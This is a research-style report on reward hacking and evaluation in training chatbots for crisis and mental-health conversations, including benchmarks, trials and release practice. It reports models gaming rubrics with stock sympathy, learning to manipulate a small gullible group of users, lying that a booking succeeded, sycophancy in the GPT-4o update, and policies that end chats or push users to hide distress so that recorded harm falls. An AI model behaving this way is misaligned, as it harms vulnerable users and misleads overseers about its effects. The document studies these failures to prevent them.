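
The model tended to discover a bias sooner when the feature it favored already appeared in good replies. This pattern comes from only six runs, but it's worrying for conversations about distress, where a phrase such as "that sounds really hard" often accompanies a good reply. Training reinforces the phrase along with everything else in the reply, and the phrase is by far the easiest part to repeat. The sign of this failure is that a phrase spreads through replies to very different people while scores from a judge without the same bias don't rise.

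Judges also give credit for things a reply doesn't contain. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with either a weak or a strong judge. At regular intervals, they had a panel of three leading models recheck the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. On medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

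The most common judging error was to give full credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion. For example, a rubric for crisis conversations might require the policy to ask about both suicidal thoughts and access to lethal means, but the judge would give full credit to a policy that asked only about suicidal thoughts.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each overrate empty sympathy 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will overrate the same reply 0.8% of the time, but if they always overrate the same replies, the figure is still 20%. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the two made the same kinds of error in nearly the same proportions. A panel of similar models would therefore probably make some of the same mistakes.

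The form of the score may matter too. In *Echo-N1* (2025), a project on empathetic dialogue, a reward model that scored each reply on a numerical scale led to severe reward hacking. Comparing replies with a reference answer and scoring them as good or bad made training more robust. With a pass-or-fail score, adding more sympathetic phrases to a reply that already passes earns no extra reward.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a stopping signal that needs no second judge. They collect the replies the model writes when shown the rubric, then calculate how likely it would be to write them without it. When this probability stops rising, the model has stopped learning what the rubric rewards. In every run, the signal and the panel's score peaked within 100 training steps of each other. But the panel used the same rubric, so neither measure can show that the rubric rewards the wrong things.

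### A crisis number and nothing else

Rubrics can reward the wrong things. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the model trained with the strong judge and from the original model. Judges who used the medical rubrics preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but when the same judges compared the answers without rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored about one point higher than the original for completeness and almost three points lower for conciseness, with smaller drops in relevance and factual correctness.

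The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for including something in an answer, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. The evidence is correlational, but the same imbalance could affect a crisis conversation. Suppose somebody writes that they have stopped seeing the point of anything since the funeral, and a rubric is used to score two replies.

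| Criterion | Points | Stock reply | Engaged reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a crisis number | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Expresses sympathy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Encourages the person to talk to someone | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Asks whether they are thinking of suicide | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Responds to something they said | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** | **7** | **5** |

The stock reply scores highest even though it doesn't mention the funeral. Giving more points for asking about suicide wouldn't solve this, because the policy could add a stock question to that reply.

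The problem shows in the replies, which become interchangeable. If a reader could move a reply from one crisis conversation to another without anyone noticing, it doesn't respond to either person. Counting referrals would hide this, because the number of referrals goes up.

*Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which a model follows the scoring rules but writes clinically meaningless replies. To guard against this, the study combines several scores, including ones for empathy, emotional fit and relevance to the patient's situation. The relevance score should penalise a stock reply, but the other two could still favour one that sounds sad at the right moment.

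*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead generates a new rubric at each turn, so what earns a reward can change as the conversation develops. These rubrics could reward a question about the funeral now and a referral two turns later. However, the paper warns that an adaptive reward may make the policy more persuasive as well as more supportive.

### Approval and longer use

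Approval is the easiest signal to collect from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would mark a reply with a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, giving this prediction a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to the three versions.

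Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and by 28% with the larger one. The most visible change was a bubblier tone. According to the paper's introduction, the training maintained helpfulness and safety, but both scores fell in the reported results. Users tend not to give hearts to refusals, even proper ones, so the reward model sometimes penalised replies for being safe.

Meta chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them early on were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. Continued use is a reasonable measure of satisfaction for people who want recipes, but people who have become dependent on the chatbot also keep coming back.

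Approval also seems to be a poor guide in the conversations that matter most here. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe signs of distorted beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe signs received a thumbs-up more often than average.

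Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The woman with the letter might feel the same way, whatever rating she gave when Claude finished it. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Still, a reward based on these ratings would push the policy in the wrong direction. Even a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

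If a policy optimizes for approval or longer use, its ratings and session lengths will rise while independent readers judge its conversations to be worse. Another sign is that at-risk users consult the chatbot about a growing number of ordinary decisions.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct experiment on this failure, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and had it talk in four settings to simulated users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained the model to make approved replies more likely and the others less likely, then repeated the process with new conversations.

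| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the user to act on it |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | Lie that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice about trying something harmful | The user doing it and enjoying it at first | Leave out the drawbacks |
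| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Because it was unrealistic to assume that every user in therapy-style talk would reward encouragement, the researchers also made most users approve of sound advice. Only a small group, whose background suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. Even when this group was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else sound advice.

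Suppose 98% of users like sensible advice, 2% like harmful replies, and each user gives 1 for the kind they like and −1 for the other. Giving everyone sensible advice earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02, or 0.96, while giving each group what it likes earns 1. The model can get the extra 0.04 only by harming the 2%, who are the easiest to influence, and the reward doesn't penalize that harm.

The effect showed little sign of weakening when fewer than 2% of users were open to manipulation. This matters because OpenAI estimates that only 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, and a safety test that averages over all users could easily miss harm to a group that small. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did miss it in this study, where the model trained with 2% of users open to manipulation scored no worse than the original.

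Williams and colleagues then tried two defences. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm, even when such examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the safety tests, which made the problem harder to detect.

They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but not reliably. In therapy-style talk, the trained model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that had passed the filter. In the booking setting, it stopped lying about the booking but began discouraging users from making one, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. A hard constraint on lying would probably have the same effect, because it would block one way to earn the reward and leave the others open.

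When the model could reason in private before replying, it almost always justified the harmful reply as being for the user's own good. TrajSafe also writes out its reasoning before giving advice, and if its reward were faulty, that reasoning might sound just as caring.

The users were all simulated. In three of the settings, the model being trained also simulated their feedback, and the researchers admit that the setting about trying something harmful is unrealistic. They also chose settings in which they expected manipulation to be rewarded. The experiment therefore can't show how often real users reward harmful replies, but it does show that a model can learn to give such replies even if very few users reward them.

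### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model used by hundreds of millions of people, showed how rewarding a model for approval can go wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version.

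The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up more than a third of the total weight, the flattering reply gets the higher combined score and training favours it, even though the main signal hasn't changed. It is unclear how much of the real update's behaviour came from the ratings, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and the update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and newer data.

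The model did well in OpenAI's own tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. Steven Adler, who later analysed the Brooks transcripts, told Fortune (2025) that the model clearly had different goals from the ones OpenAI wanted.

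A trial that measures user approval can't show when a model has become too good at getting approval. The useful warning came from testers whose opinions weren't part of the reward. OpenAI has since promised to block a release over such concerns even when user trials look good.

Restoring the old version didn't get rid of sycophancy. Allan Brooks's conversation with GPT-4o took place in May, after the rollback.

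### Ending the conversation and moving the harm

A policy can also lower its recorded harm by ending conversations early, even if users continue them elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 conversations would each contain four risky turns, or 4,000 in total. If the policy learns to end each conversation at the first flag, the company records only 1,000 risky turns, a fall of 75%. But if 60% of the users continue elsewhere and each has five more risky turns, that adds 3,000 the company doesn't record, and the total is still 4,000.

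The harm also becomes more concentrated. The 400 people who stopped had one risky turn each, and the other 600 had six each. Ending the conversations reduces the total number of risky turns only when q × m is less than 3, where q is the share of users who carry on and m is the number of further risky turns each of them has. If 80% of users carried on for five more risky turns each, the total would rise to 5,000.

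If the 600 users opened a new chat with the same company, the company would record all 4,000 risky turns but count 1,600 conversations. The average would fall from 4 risky turns per conversation to 2.5, which looks like an improvement of more than a third. Counting risky turns per person per week would avoid this error, but it still wouldn't capture what people do on another company's chatbot or on their own.

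An intervention may have moved harm elsewhere if the conversation is shorter but the user opens a new chat on the same subject, or if the user disappears straight after the intervention. Giving ended conversations a separate value in the reward helps only if that value includes what happens elsewhere, which the company usually doesn't know.

A hard constraint can stop the policy from closing the chat on a user at risk, but the policy may still learn to make users leave by themselves, for example by repeating the same suggestion until they give up. Han and colleagues saw a similar problem in a model they had trained too hard on hearts from users. Because users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, the model began repeating lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which a constraint on closing the chat would not have prevented.

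### Teaching users to hide distress

A policy can also look better than it is when users stop mentioning suicide because the system always responds with the same script. Suppose 50 of 100 people at risk say so openly in the first month and 30 do so in the third, although all 100 are still in the same danger. Disclosures have fallen by 40%, so a reward that counts them as harm will increase. When the company trains the next version on these conversations, it reinforces the script.

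The evidence for this failure is only indirect. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) cite psychological research suggesting that heavy-handed guidance can make people disengage through reactance, the tendency to resist pressure. Some Reddit users in Foote and colleagues' trial became defensive when a chatbot confronted them about their comments. Neither finding concerns people hiding suicidal thoughts from a chatbot.

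Simulations are unlikely to show users learning to hide their distress. A simulated user normally starts each conversation without any memory of the last one, so it can't learn to keep quiet. In live use, one would expect open statements of distress to become rarer while indirect ones do not. People might ask on behalf of a friend, present their situation as fiction, or delete a sentence before sending it. A company could also compare disclosures to the chatbot with answers to a confidential survey. If only the disclosures fall, people are probably hiding their distress from the chatbot.

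More judges wouldn't help here, because they would all be reading conversations that no longer contained the distress. Early stopping and limits on drift might slow the process, but the company can't use them to detect it.

### The case for training on long-term wellbeing

These failures come from rewarding the wrong thing, so one response is to change the reward. Anderson and colleagues argue that AI companies should offer at least one version of their assistants that they train and test for users' long-term wellbeing, meaning how well people function and how their lives go rather than how they feel in the moment. Users would choose this version, could ask for a coach that challenges them or an assistant that simply does what they say, and could always overrule it. The researchers offer this user control as their main answer to the charge of paternalism.

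They argue that people now bring chatbots problems for which the welcome answer and the useful one often differ. Their example is someone who keeps asking whether a love interest's silence means anything. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply and will get a good rating each time, but hearing it for weeks can keep the person from facing what is going on. No single reply is bad enough to get a poor rating, so the reward has to cover the whole course of the conversations.

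Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal, each needing more resources than the last. The first would be a score for each reply, based on features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty or consider another person's point of view. The second would come from a model trained to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. The third would come from following people over time and favouring the conversations that led to less regret.

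A policy can score well on an easily measured signal without helping the user, just as it can with a rubric. For example, it could learn to invite everyone to consider another point of view, including someone describing an abusive partner.

The prediction model is safer if it only helps to spread credit for a real outcome across a conversation. One method, potential-based shaping, adds a bonus at each turn of

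γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is the predicted outcome before (s) and after (s′) the turn, and γ is the discount factor. If Φ is set to zero at the end, the discounted bonuses cancel out except for an amount that depends only on how the conversation began. A bad prediction can then make training slower, but it can't change which policy is best. The protection disappears if the company has no real outcome and uses the prediction instead. The prediction is then just another proxy, and training can overoptimise it.

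Real outcomes are scarce and noisy. Suppose a better way of replying raises users' wellbeing a month later by 0.05 standard deviations. By the usual standards for a trial, detecting that difference would take about 6,300 survey responses from each of two groups. If one user in ten responds, the company has to contact 63,000 people per group to compare two ways of replying. Reinforcement learning makes thousands of such comparisons.

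Outcomes also have many causes. If the woman with the letter feels better a month later, a new job may be the reason. Referrals go mainly to people who are worse off, which can make the referrals look less effective than they are. Randomised trials can separate these effects, but they are much easier to use for testing a finished policy than for training one.

A policy can also game a wellbeing score. Suppose half of 100 users rate their lives at 8 out of 10 and half at 4, for an average of 6. If the policy annoys 40 of the unhappier users so much that they never answer the follow-up, the average rises to 7.3. The policy could also raise the ratings by persuading people that they are doing well, without improving anything else.

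A reward based on users' answers also depends on when the company asks. In the second week of his delusion, Brooks might have scored very highly on a questionnaire about meaning and achievement, and a policy trained on his answers would have learned to encourage him. His answers two months later would have been different, but the longer a company waits, the more other events affect the answers.

Anderson and colleagues accept that measuring long-term wellbeing is difficult and raises privacy concerns. They reply that companies already train on approval and engagement, signals that also affect people's lives and that nobody checks against later outcomes. This is a good argument for collecting the outcomes but a weaker one for training on them straight away, and the researchers suggest using follow-ups for evaluation first. Letting users choose the mode also limits whom it can protect, since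 Brooks would have had little reason to choose a coach that challenged him.

Keeping outcomes out of training seems the best defence for now. The company would train the policy on scores from judges and simulations, then check each version against outcomes from follow-ups, which never enter the reward. If the scores rise but the outcomes don't improve, the policy is probably exploiting flaws in the scoring. This check can catch more of the failures than a second judge can, because it doesn't depend on reading the conversation.

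The follow-ups remain informative only while the company uses them sparingly. Even choosing the best of ten versions by their follow-up results is a mild form of optimisation. The winning version's result will be partly luck, so the company should test that version again on new users before claiming that it helps people.

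## Testing whether the interventions help people

Suppose a company has trained a policy that asks the woman about her letter before writing it. The company has several ways to test whether this is an improvement, but the cheapest ones reveal the least about her. The table orders them by how much they can show.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the training judge | Training raised its own target | Whether the policy has learned the judge's blind spots |
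| Score from an independent judge | The gain doesn't depend on one judge's quirks | Whether both judges make the same mistakes |
| Clinicians' ratings of transcripts | Experts approve of the replies | How a user would have reacted to them |
| Role-play with people | The policy can cope with human replies | How somebody in real danger would reply |
| Randomised trial | The policy changed whatever the trial measured | Rare harms, and anything after the trial ends |
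| Later outcomes | How people fared | Whether the policy was the reason, unless chance decided who got it |

An independent judge is useful even when it seems to agree with the training judge. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight chatbots encourage users who treat them as a friend, a partner or a replacement for human company. Claude Sonnet 4 played four users, who grew steadily more attached to the chatbot in some conversations but not in a control version. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 each scored every reply in the 800 conversations.

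The two judges' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80, but they led to opposite conclusions on 10 of the 24 preregistered comparisons. In seven of those, the judges disagreed about the direction of the effect. The high correlation came largely from differences between chatbots. Within a single chatbot's conversations, the correlation averaged only 0.47, which is the more relevant figure for a developer comparing two versions of the same system.

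Paid clinicians can replace the judge models entirely. The company Mpathic did this for mPACT, a benchmark whose suicide test has 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns. GeekWire reports that trained clinicians scored each reply for both helpful and harmful behaviour. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that 50 clinicians designed the role plays, and that the models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. Arnaiz-Rodriguez (2026) audited five models and found a similar weakness with indirect signs of risk, along with a reliance on formulaic replies.

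Role-play adds a person who can react, and it can show a smaller gain than simulation does. In Google DeepMind's intake study, the gain when psychiatrists did the role-playing and scoring was a third of the gain in full simulation.

### Benchmarks for users in crisis

Most published tests use invented users and judge models. In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide, self-harm and related distress, and 25 models supplied the replies. Three judge models checked each final reply against a list of criteria specific to that conversation. A language model drafted most of the lists, but clinicians reworded 88.5% of the criteria it drafted and added many of their own.

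The best model met 88.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%. Models were much better at avoiding harm than at doing something useful. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harm, 70.3% for directing people to help and 46.0% for calming the situation.

Rein and colleagues found that models that fully recognised a crisis missed at least one of the steps clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular service, in 35.3% of conversations. They examined 200 of the conversations with a missed step and found that the model still offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them. Together, these figures imply that models that fully recognised a crisis offered no such route about 2% of the time. Press reports made the results sound worse. UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help* gave the failure rate as 35% of test conversations.

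The scoring rule also penalises some reasonable behaviour. It counts only the final reply, and in 21% of the examined multi-turn conversations, the model had offered a route to help earlier but left it out of that reply. This may be right if the user has just declined it. Longer replies also tend to score higher, although somebody in distress may not read a long reply in full. The top model's median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and adjusting for length moved the top model from first place to seventh.

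One model returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a filter. This happened in 34.2% of the conversations where the user grew more agitated but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A benchmark that treats an empty response as a safe refusal would have scored all of these as successes.

*VERA-MH* replaces the scripted user with a simulated one who can respond and can leave out of frustration. Of its 100 simulated users, 90 have some degree of suicide risk. In the recommended test, each user has two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot. A judge model then answers up to 35 questions about whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, stayed supportive and was open about its limits. Clinicians who used the same questions agreed well with one another, at 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance. Bentley, the corresponding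 author on the published validation, works for Spring Health, which developed the benchmark, so independent replication would be welcome.

The test apparently doesn't penalize needless interventions, even though it includes ten users without any risk. When the judge finds no risk in a conversation, it marks every category as not relevant and stops, so a chatbot could give those ten users a crisis number without losing credit. The judge can also skip the question of referral when a user denies having suicidal thoughts. In the woman's case, the chatbot would get credit for asking about suicide and no penalty for accepting her claim that she was moving to Lisbon.

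Transluce, a research organisation, ran the largest of these tests, with more than 50,000 simulated conversations across 77 model variants, and published the results in August 2026. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations, while the newest models did so in roughly 2% to 36%. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. In the few cases where models helped users prepare for death, the help included writing farewell notes to loved ones. A policy could make the same mistake with the woman's letter.

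Transluce also had access to the consumer apps, which outsiders seldom test at scale. The apps showed banners with crisis resources but were otherwise not generally safer than the versions that developers use.

### Timing and needless intervention

*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured how soon chatbots fail. GPT-5.2 simulated 50 patients who talked to DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 for up to 20 turns. Each conversation ended when the chatbot first crossed a boundary, for example by promising that everything would be fine or taking on the role of therapist. The first breach came at turn 9.21 on average when the patient followed a planned path, and at turn 4.64 when the patient adapted to the chatbot's last reply. The two kinds of patient produced breaches at similar rates overall, so a test that ignored timing would have found little difference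 between them.

In *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026), a simulated client tries to provoke a failure over as many as ten turns, and the program revises its approach up to five times. *MHSafeEval* found a clinically significant failure in 91.4% to 99.7% of attempts, depending on the model. These percentages come from a search for the worst case, and repeated tries raise the chance of finding a failure. For example, a chatbot that fails in half of its conversations will fail at least once in five independent conversations about 97% of the time.

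MHSafeEval counts one form of over-intervention as a harm: treating a normal emotional reaction as a disorder. Suhas and colleagues' therapy test penalises over-intervention more directly, by marking misplaced crisis resources as errors.

| Test | Longest conversation | Does it measure timing? | Does it penalise needless intervention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rein and colleagues | 5 user messages | No | Only moralising, and every user is distressed |
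| *VERA-MH* | 30 turns | No | Apparently not |
| Lee and colleagues | 10 turns | No | Partly |
| Singh and colleagues | 12 turns | It scores each turn | No, the most distant reply scores best |
| Cheng and colleagues | 20 turns | Yes, the first breach | No |
| Suhas and colleagues | Single moments | No | Yes |

No test in the table measures both when a system intervenes and the downside of intervening with somebody who is fine. A better test would pair the woman's conversation with that of a real emigrant who makes the same requests, then check whether and when the chatbot intervenes with a question in each.

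It would still need agreement on when the chatbot should ask. Rein and colleagues had three clinicians label 492 individual replies for safety, and their agreement was close to chance (a kappa of about 0.03). The same clinicians reached a kappa of 0.64 when they judged the final replies on specific criteria. Kappa can be very low when nearly every reply gets the same label, so the first figure may understate their agreement. The researchers still considered the labels unusable and withdrew their measure of decline from turn to turn.

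### Inferring a policy from transcripts

Benchmarks show how a system treats invented users. **Inverse reinforcement learning** instead uses recorded conversations to estimate the reward that best explains what the system did. An auditor can then compare the policy implied by that reward across systems or over time.

Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, applied the method to about 47,000 turns with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. A language model first labelled each user message as one of five states, such as inner distress or asking for help. It labelled each reply as one of seven actions, such as advice, a follow-up question or emotional validation. The researchers counted how often each state followed each combination of state and action. They then fitted a reward for every combination so that the resulting policy matched the transcripts as closely as possible.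 The policy has the form

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

where Q(s, a) is the estimated long-run value of action a in state s, and the sum covers all the available actions. If there were only two actions, with values of 1 and 0, the policy would choose them 73% and 27% of the time.

GPT-4.1 mostly gave advice to users in inner distress, and did so about 30 percentage points more often than Replika, which tended to ask questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, perhaps because its users talk to many different characters.

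The GPT-4.1 conversations covered four weekly sessions, so the researchers could track changes over time. When users expressed inner distress, the probability of a follow-up question fell by 8.3 percentage points a week, or about 25 points from the first week to the fourth. When the distress had an external cause, the probability fell by 6.5 points a week. Replies that set a boundary, pushed back or referred the user elsewhere became more common when users expressed inner distress, though very little of that increase was pushback. The mix of user states stayed stable, so a change in what users expressed doesn't seem to explain the decline in follow-up questions.

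Chu and colleagues interpret this as gradual disengagement. A more innocent explanation is that the chatbot's memory of earlier sessions already contained some of the answers. Clearing that memory before some of the fourth-week sessions would help to separate the two explanations. The audit also did not measure whether users fared worse when they received fewer questions.

The data have other limits. The GPT-4.1 conversations came from a controlled study of 110 people with minimal instructions, so they may not represent ChatGPT in ordinary use. The other conversations came from users who chose what to donate, and 47 Replika conversations supplied more than half of all turns. The labelling model found only about a third of the replies that the researchers classed as boundaries, pushback or referrals.

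Overall, the method predicted new replies only about as well as counting how often each action followed each state, though it did better in rare states. The state covers only the latest message, so the woman's letter would probably count as an ordinary request, whatever she had asked before. The estimated reward only summarises behaviour, so researchers can't use it to recover the reward that a company used in training.

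The audit would still be useful after a release, with conversations sampled every week and the results split by user group, because an average over all users could hide differences between groups. In exploratory comparisons, for example, GPT-4.1 asked follow-up questions about external distress 27 percentage points less often when people had high depression, anxiety and loneliness scores.

### Estimating a new policy from old conversations

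Before release, a company could apply off-policy evaluation to its old records. The method gives more weight to records in which the old system did what the new one would probably do. The weight of a conversation is

w = Π π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

where Π means multiplying the ratios for all its turns. The average of w times the recorded outcome is then an estimate of the new policy's average outcome.

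The estimate becomes unreliable when the policies differ a lot. Suppose the old policy ended 1% of conversations with agitated users and the new one would end 50%. Each recorded ending then counts fifty times (0.5/0.01), and every other conversation counts about half. In 10,000 records, 100 endings carry half the total weight. If two of those 100 users came to serious harm, they would add 1 percentage point to the estimated rate of harm, and three would add 1.5 points.

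The usual formula for the effective number of records, (Σw)²/Σw², gives about 400 here, so the company's 10,000 conversations provide roughly as much information as 400 held under the new policy. If the new policy ended only 2% of conversations, the effective number would be about 9,900, so the method works well for small changes.

Long conversations make the problem worse because the ratios multiply across turns. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take the recorded action at each of ten turns, that conversation gets a weight of 1,024.

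Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but changes which policy it describes. With a cap of 10, endings would supply a sixth of the total weight, so the estimate would describe a policy that ends about 17% of conversations. Doubly robust estimation instead uses a model to predict the outcome of each action, and uses the weighted records only to correct the model's errors. This helps when the predictions are good, but a prediction error on one of the 100 endings is still multiplied by fifty.

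All of these methods require knowing how likely the old policy was to choose each action. A company that plans to use them has to deliberately vary its replies and record the probabilities, at least where the alternatives are safe.

### Randomising moments

A micro-randomised trial produces such records by design. HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages walking, randomised up to five times a day whether to send a suggestion, then counted the user's steps over the next half hour. It excluded moments when a message could be dangerous, such as when the user was driving. Because the remaining moments were randomised, the difference in steps between those with and without a suggestion estimates the suggestion's immediate effect. Researchers can also check whether the effect depends on the time of day or fades as people get used to the messages.

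Oralytics, an app that prompts people to brush their teeth, used a reinforcement learning algorithm to adjust the probability of sending a prompt. Every decision remained partly random, so researchers could still compare sending a prompt with not sending one.

A chatbot could randomise between two replies that clinicians consider equally good. When the woman's messages give moderate cause for concern, the chatbot might ask directly about suicide or ask more generally how she has been since losing her job. HeartSteps did not randomise while participants were driving, which suggests that a chatbot should not randomise once somebody has stated a suicidal intention.

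The number of decisions would be much smaller, though. A hundred people with five decisions a day for six weeks provide 21,000 decisions about walking, but the same people might have only a few conversations that call for a question about suicide. A question asked on Monday may also change what the woman is willing to say on Thursday, so its effect may not be limited to one conversation.

The outcome is also harder to choose. A walking app is meant to get people to walk more, which a step count measures directly, but a user's answer to a question is only an early sign that the question helped. In the Reddit trial, a gentler chatbot produced more reflective conversations but no detectable change in what people posted later.

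### Randomising people

To learn whether a policy leaves people better off months later, a trial has to assign each person to one policy for the whole period. The comparison group should get the existing fixed safeguards, since withholding them would be indefensible and would make the new policy look better than it is.

If p₁ and p₂ are the rates of a bad outcome in the two groups, the number of people needed in each is about

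n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a fall from 10% to 8%, n is about 3,200 participants per group. If 30% of participants never answer the follow-up, the trial has to recruit about 4,600 per group. Detecting a fall from 10% to 9% would require 13,500 per group even if everyone answered.

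Recruitment would be nearly impossible for a small company. NPR quotes a figure of 0.15% for the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a service with 100,000 weekly users would have about 150 such people a week. If one in ten agreed to take part, recruiting 6,400 would take more than eight years. OpenAI could in principle recruit that many ChatGPT users within a day. Smaller companies would have to pool their trials or rely on evidence from the large ones.

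Existing trials have tested whether mental health chatbots reduce symptoms, not whether intervening in harmful conversations helps people. Suhas and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 18 randomised trials with 3,477 participants, in which the chatbots modestly reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety. The benefit peaked at about eight weeks and there was no substantial effect at three months, so a trial that stopped at eight weeks would have missed the decline.

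A trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot, found significant improvements among 210 people. The sample was large enough to detect a change in average symptoms but far too small to compare rare harms. Trials like this can show whether a chatbot helps, but they don't compare different rules for when it should ask a question, refer the person to other help or carry on with the conversation.

### Releasing a learned policy

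No company will run a trial with thousands of people for every update, so companies have to gather evidence during the release itself while limiting the damage from a bad policy. The first step is to test the **fixed safeguards**, which are the rules for stated suicidal intentions, suicide methods and ending chats in a crisis. These rules stay outside the learned policy and need their own tests, including how often the detector misses a stated intention.

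The new policy can then run in **shadow mode**, where it reads live conversations and records what it would do while the existing system continues to reply. This shows how often the policy would intervene, and with whom, before it affects anybody. Clinicians can review the cases where the two systems disagree. Shadow mode can't show how users would react, because they never receive the new policy's replies.

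After that, the company should switch the policy on for a small, randomly chosen group of consenting adults and expand in stages. The early stages can rule out only common harms. If none of n people comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 at-risk users, that is 0.3%, or about 4,000 of the 1.35 million people a week in NPR's calculation.

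Human reviewers should read whole conversations and answer specific questions, such as whether the system asked about access to lethal means. Clinicians agreed with each other much more on such questions than on whether a single reply was safe. The sample must include conversations where the policy did not intervene, so that reviewers can find people it missed.

The company should compare results by age, language, length of use and signs of risk or dependence, because an average can hide harm to a small minority. If it tests 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level, about one will look harmed by chance, so it should retest any worrying result on a fresh sample before dismissing it.

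The policy should not keep learning from live chats without supervision. Training on users' reactions can lead it to manipulate the most suggestible users, and a policy that changes every day is no longer the one the company tested. Learning during use was acceptable for Oralytics because its worst mistake was probably a badly timed message about brushing. For conversations about suicide, the company should freeze each version, inspect any new data before training on it, and put the retrained version through the same stages.

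The company should write down the conditions for withdrawing a policy before releasing it, while nobody has good results to defend. One confirmed case of help with a suicide method might be enough. Other conditions could be a rise in missed emergencies among the reviewed conversations, or a drop, like the one in the GPT-4.1 audit, in follow-up questions to at-risk users. Withdrawing a policy should require weaker evidence than expanding it, since a false alarm only restores the previous version temporarily. Reviewers should also be able to stop a release if they are uneasy despite good metrics, as some of OpenAI's testers were before the GPT-4o update.
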